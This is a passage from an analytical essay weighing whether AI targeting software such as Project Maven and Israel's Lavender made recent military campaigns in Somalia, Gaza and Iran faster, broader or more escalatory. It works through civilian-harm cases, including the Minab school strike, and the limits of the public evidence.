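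Researchers could also study target nomination more cheaply with the West Point format. Each officer would judge ten proposed strikes instead of ten aircraft, and some of the targets recommended by the software would be lawful and correctly identified but likely to provoke the enemy. The experiment would show whether the software makes officers less likely to notice that danger, but not how an enemy would respond.

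If the flash-war argument is right, escalation in the full experiment should increase most in the version that automates engagement, especially when the two forces are close together. If the rival argument is right, escalation should also increase with automated detection, attribution and nomination, even though a person approves every strike. If escalation increased by about the same amount in every automated version, the time saved would matter more than the stage at which software saved it.

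## What fielded AI targeting systems show

American and Israeli forces have used AI targeting systems in several conflicts. The software worked almost entirely before authorization or after the strike, and people approved the attacks. These conflicts therefore provide evidence about the early stages of the kill chain rather than about flash wars. This evidence is limited because the militaries have published very little about what the software did.

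### How Maven gets from footage to a target list

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage using computer vision, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement. The data company Palantir replaced Google, and officers now use Palantir's Maven Smart System.

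The process starts with detection. Contractors train image-recognition models on pictures and videos from drones and satellites. The military runs these models on new footage, where the models mark anything that resembles the objects they were trained to recognize. The first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

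The Maven Smart System then combines detections with other data, such as radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications, so that a truck in a video and a radio signal from the same place can appear on one display. This helps if the sources are independent and up to date. But if an old database mislabels a building, the system can attach that wrong label to a sharp new image.

Officers can request a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and the system ranks them by importance. It can suggest which unit should attack each target, from what direction and with which munition. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

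Klare credits some of these functions to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was added to Maven in late 2024. Other accounts give it a smaller role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as a tool that scans and summarizes documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but is used with Maven to identify points of interest.

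| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks vehicles, people and buildings in images | Decide where to look and which marks matter |
| Fix | Proposes a label and adds other intelligence | Confirm what the object is |
| Track | Follows a moving object | Direct the sensors |
| Target | Lists and ranks targets, suggests weapons and units | Check the target and authorize the strike |
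| Engage | Helps send the plan to the unit | Fire the weapon |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and proposes new targets | Decide whether to strike again |

Maven's accuracy depends heavily on conditions. Air Force Times puts it at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that it can fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, where weather can quickly change the landscape. These figures are hard to interpret because they count both missing a tank and labeling a bus as a tank as errors, though only the second creates a false target.

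### A vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right arm.

Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's summary of Manson's reporting, Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

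If this is right, the software worked as its designers intended, because it detected a real vehicle. The commander had the harder task of judging, in the middle of a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. Without the detection, the commander might not have faced that decision, and a more sensitive detector gives people more decisions like it.

Barakat described the attack to NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The evidence for the AI's role is Manson's reporting, published seven years later. It is unclear whether the software labeled the vehicle hostile or only marked it, and whether someone would have spotted it moments later anyway.

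The attack on the vehicle in Barisha harmed civilians, but there is no sign that it widened the war the United States was already fighting against Islamic State.

### Eighty-five targets in one night

In January 2024, a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three US soldiers. The United States blamed Iranian-backed militias, and on the night of February 2 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. US leaders had attributed the attack and decided to retaliate before the strikes began, and no incoming attack forced them to choose within minutes.

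Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars, working with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters from a parked car when a strike hit it. A Central Command spokesperson first told the reporters that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

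Both statements could be true, because a command that keeps no record of when it used AI would later find no indication that it had. But then the first statement would provide almost no evidence.

Moore's account shows that Maven helped find targets that night, but does not show that it found this one. There is also no evidence that a software error killed al-Rawi, since the planners may have meant to hit the car.

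Iraq's government condemned the strikes and said they had hit its security forces. The strikes did not lead to open war between the United States and Iran at the time. Maven may have helped planners prepare more targets, but Central Command has not said how many of the 85 they would have had without it.

### Twenty seconds per name

Israel used two AI systems to nominate targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked it on October 7, 2023. The Gospel produces potential targets, mostly buildings, so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. Lavender identifies people, and at one stage had listed 37,000 as potential targets based on their apparent links to Hamas.

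An Israeli intelligence source said that he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, so authorization would barely limit how many people the army could attack.

The review times and the description of officers as rubber stamps come from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

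If the sources are right, Lavender is the best example of target nomination expanding a campaign, because a staff working by hand would have struggled to compile so many names. But commanders, not the software, chose or tolerated treating an apparent link to Hamas as reason enough to kill someone and 20 seconds as enough time to check. There is no public evidence that either system caused the war to spread beyond Gaza.

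### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. American officials praised the speed of their software. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sifted data "in seconds" and helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that officers now used a single system to go from identifying a target to acting on it.

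The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including 1,500 in Iran's air defenses, 1,450 in its industry and over 2,000 in its command and control, according to Klare. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The April count is not the final total, because by mid-July the United States was bombing Iran again and had done so for six days in a row, according to a post quoted under *US Military Hasn't Conducted Standard Review of Intelligence Tied to Strike* (2026).

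"Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, ranked it or just displayed it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) confirms that Central Command used Claude through Maven, and The Decoder reports that the two together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Many fixed targets probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades.

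The number of command-and-control targets matters for escalation because a list of 2,000 such targets in a nuclear-armed country might well include some that also served its nuclear forces. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strikes there could not trigger the nuclear dangers that Acton describes.

The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from Pentagon work because the company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The dispute was partly about the engage stage of the kill chain, but the military was already using Claude in the earlier stages.

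### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the deaths range from 157 (a UN mission) to at least 175 (a letter published by the U.S. Senate, 2026). About 120 of the dead were children. An official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

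Outdated information is the best-supported explanation. The school was once inside the compound of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it.

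There may have been later warnings too. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, this was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the software's warning was correct and people ignored it.

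Accounts of AI's role differ. Albergotti's unnamed sources blame the people who built and reviewed the target list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, Klare writes that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. Both views could be partly right, since software can generate a new list from an old database.

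Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or even an internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible only if someone has set up the software to run such checks. Central Command has since changed its procedures, and Maven now flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The 1999 embassy bombing had a similar cause, and there too a doubt about the target did not reach anyone who would act on it.

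The full inquiry could settle some of this. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 23, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that retired general David Petraeus believed a person had made the final decision.

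The Minab strike is evidence about civilian harm, and possibly about what happens when staff have too many targets to check. The strike came after leaders had started the war, so it cannot explain why the war began. The American inquiry is unlikely to establish whether the strike made Iran fight harder or longer.

### Counting strikes in Somalia

Airwars, a nonprofit that records civilian harm, has made the main attempt to measure what happened after Maven arrived somewhere. Its study, which Shabibi wrote, also appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares the two years before December 2017, when Manson says Maven reached Somalia, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results:

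| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The first period had 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

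The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Airwars assembles its Somalia records from local and international news, military statements, human rights groups, government replies to information requests and Somali social media. This is probably the best available method, but it can't give a complete count. *Appendix A* (2023), a UCLA law institute's dataset, includes 329 likely strikes from these records. The US military had claimed 245 of them, and the evidence for the other 84 comes from other sources.

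A more serious problem is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

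The timing suggests that these decisions mattered a great deal. ACLED, which tracks political violence, dates a dramatic American escalation in Somalia to July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. It counted 44 air strikes, or roughly six a month, in a period that seems to end around January 2018. The average over the two years after Maven arrived was 6.4 a month, according to another group that may count strikes differently. The pace therefore appears to have risen before the software could have had much effect.

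The loosened rules may also have made each strike deadlier. The Intercept (2019) describes a report in which Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as the killing of three civilian men on November 12, 2017, a few weeks before Maven's reported arrival.

Airwars acknowledges that other factors contributed to the harm, and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced it. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the effects of AI are mixed with those of the other factors. The record could look the same if the software made each strike slightly safer while looser rules made each strike much more dangerous.

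### Who chose the scale?

In each of these conflicts, political leaders made the biggest decisions before the software played much of a role. They loosened the rules in Somalia, ordered the raid on Baghdadi, retaliated for the attack in Jordan, responded to October 7 and started the campaign against Iran.

In the Iranian case, the Trump administration had also lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). In 2025 it ended a program to reduce civilian harm. These choices would probably have led to more strikes with or without AI.

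Large, fast air campaigns also existed before AI targeting. In 2003, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions over Iraq in a month. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 13,000 targets in Iran, but it shows that leaders who want an enormous air campaign can carry one out without Maven.

The evidence that automation sped up the fighting is also fairly good. Cooper and Stanley both said it did, although they had reason to praise a system that the Pentagon had just made a permanent program. Their claims fit the reported ability to produce a new target list minutes after a strike, and an Airwars analysis which found that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

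Faster nomination seems to have strained the people who had to check the results. In the weeks before the war, staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists, greatly expanding the database reviewers had to cover (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

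Faster targeting software can speed up a campaign without widening it. If leaders choose 5,000 targets and stop when they have hit them, the software makes the war shorter and more intense. It widens the war only if the supply of new targets leads them to continue past their original aims, or to attack kinds of target they would otherwise have left alone. Lavender's 37,000 names may be an example of attacking new kinds of target. Public strike counts for Iran don't show how many targets leaders had approved before the campaign started.

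Automation could also influence leaders before they decide. Suppose a president wants to attack a rival but will do so only if the first day's strikes can disable most of its missiles. Planners say they can hit only 200 targets that day without targeting software, which is too few, but 1,000 with it, so the president attacks. The software would then be a cause of the war, even though the president decided to attack before it was used in any strike.

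There is no public evidence that this happened with Iran, but the possibility is still the best reason not to treat "politics" and "automation" as competing explanations. The record supports the view that automation made some campaigns faster and, less strongly, that it made them broader. It doesn't show that automation started any of them.

A Palantir spokesperson, by contrast, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and "the avoidance of wars". This may be true, but the cases here cannot test it, because in all of them deterrence had already failed or did not apply.

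### No known battle between autonomous weapons

There is no publicly documented case of autonomous weapons on opposing sides triggering each other and escalating a conflict. This is true even in Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of drones and such a case would seem most likely.

The United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven in 2022 to help identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results. An American commander called the war "our laboratory". But Maven works in the early stages of the kill chain, where it can improve a map of Russian vehicles but cannot start an automated exchange of fire. Even Ukrainian drone makers have been wary of automatic targeting, according to Air Force Times.

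When an autonomous drone attacks a tank, the tank's crew decides how to respond. Drones that hunt other drones come closer to a flash war, but the exchange normally ends if both crash.

Ukraine is also a poor place to look for the escalation that the flash-war argument predicts. The two armies already attack each other every day, so a brief clash between machines would probably cross no new threshold. The argument is mainly about a tense peace, such as a standoff between two navies, where the first shot would matter enormously. Nobody has yet tried autonomous weapons on both sides of such a standoff, so the lack of flash wars so far is only weak evidence that the mechanism would fail. After several years of intense drone warfare, though, it does suggest that flash wars don't happen easily.

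A small clash might also go unrecorded, as in Leys's South China Sea scenario, and each military would have reasons to keep any surviving data secret. A clash that caused a major escalation would be much harder to hide, but the militaries might still be able to hide what caused the clash.

### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it hard to establish even when a targeting system was first used. In March 2026, Airwars described Ukraine in 2022 as the first major deployment of Project Maven. By November, after Manson's book appeared, Shabibi could report that American forces had used it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia since December 2017. Anyone who compared strikes before and after 2022 to measure the effect of AI would have counted years of AI-assisted strikes as strikes made without it.

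The United States has carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026, but its Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates last year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The Pentagon also rarely says which strikes used AI, and Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that the military may not always know.

Even with better records, researchers trying to learn what Maven did in Somalia would need to compare it with a similar war fought under the same looser rules but without Maven. The closest case may be Yemen, where the Trump administration also loosened its rules in 2017. If strikes rose just as much there without Maven, the rules would probably explain most of the increase in Somalia. If they rose much less, the software would look more important. This comparison requires knowing whether American forces were using Maven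 in Yemen, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

The Iran campaign has no obvious comparison because it had its own aims, enemy, commanders and weapons. Maven supported nearly all of it, so there is also no large group of strikes made without the software. Internal records could still help by showing how many targets leaders approved before February 28, how many Maven added later, how many were rejected by reviewers, and whether anyone extended the campaign because new targets were available.

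Those records would cover only the American side. Escalation also depends on how Iranian leaders, or militia commanders in Iraq, understood the strikes and what they considered doing in return. A government that nearly widened a war has little reason to reveal it, so the cases that came closest to escalation may be the hardest to find.
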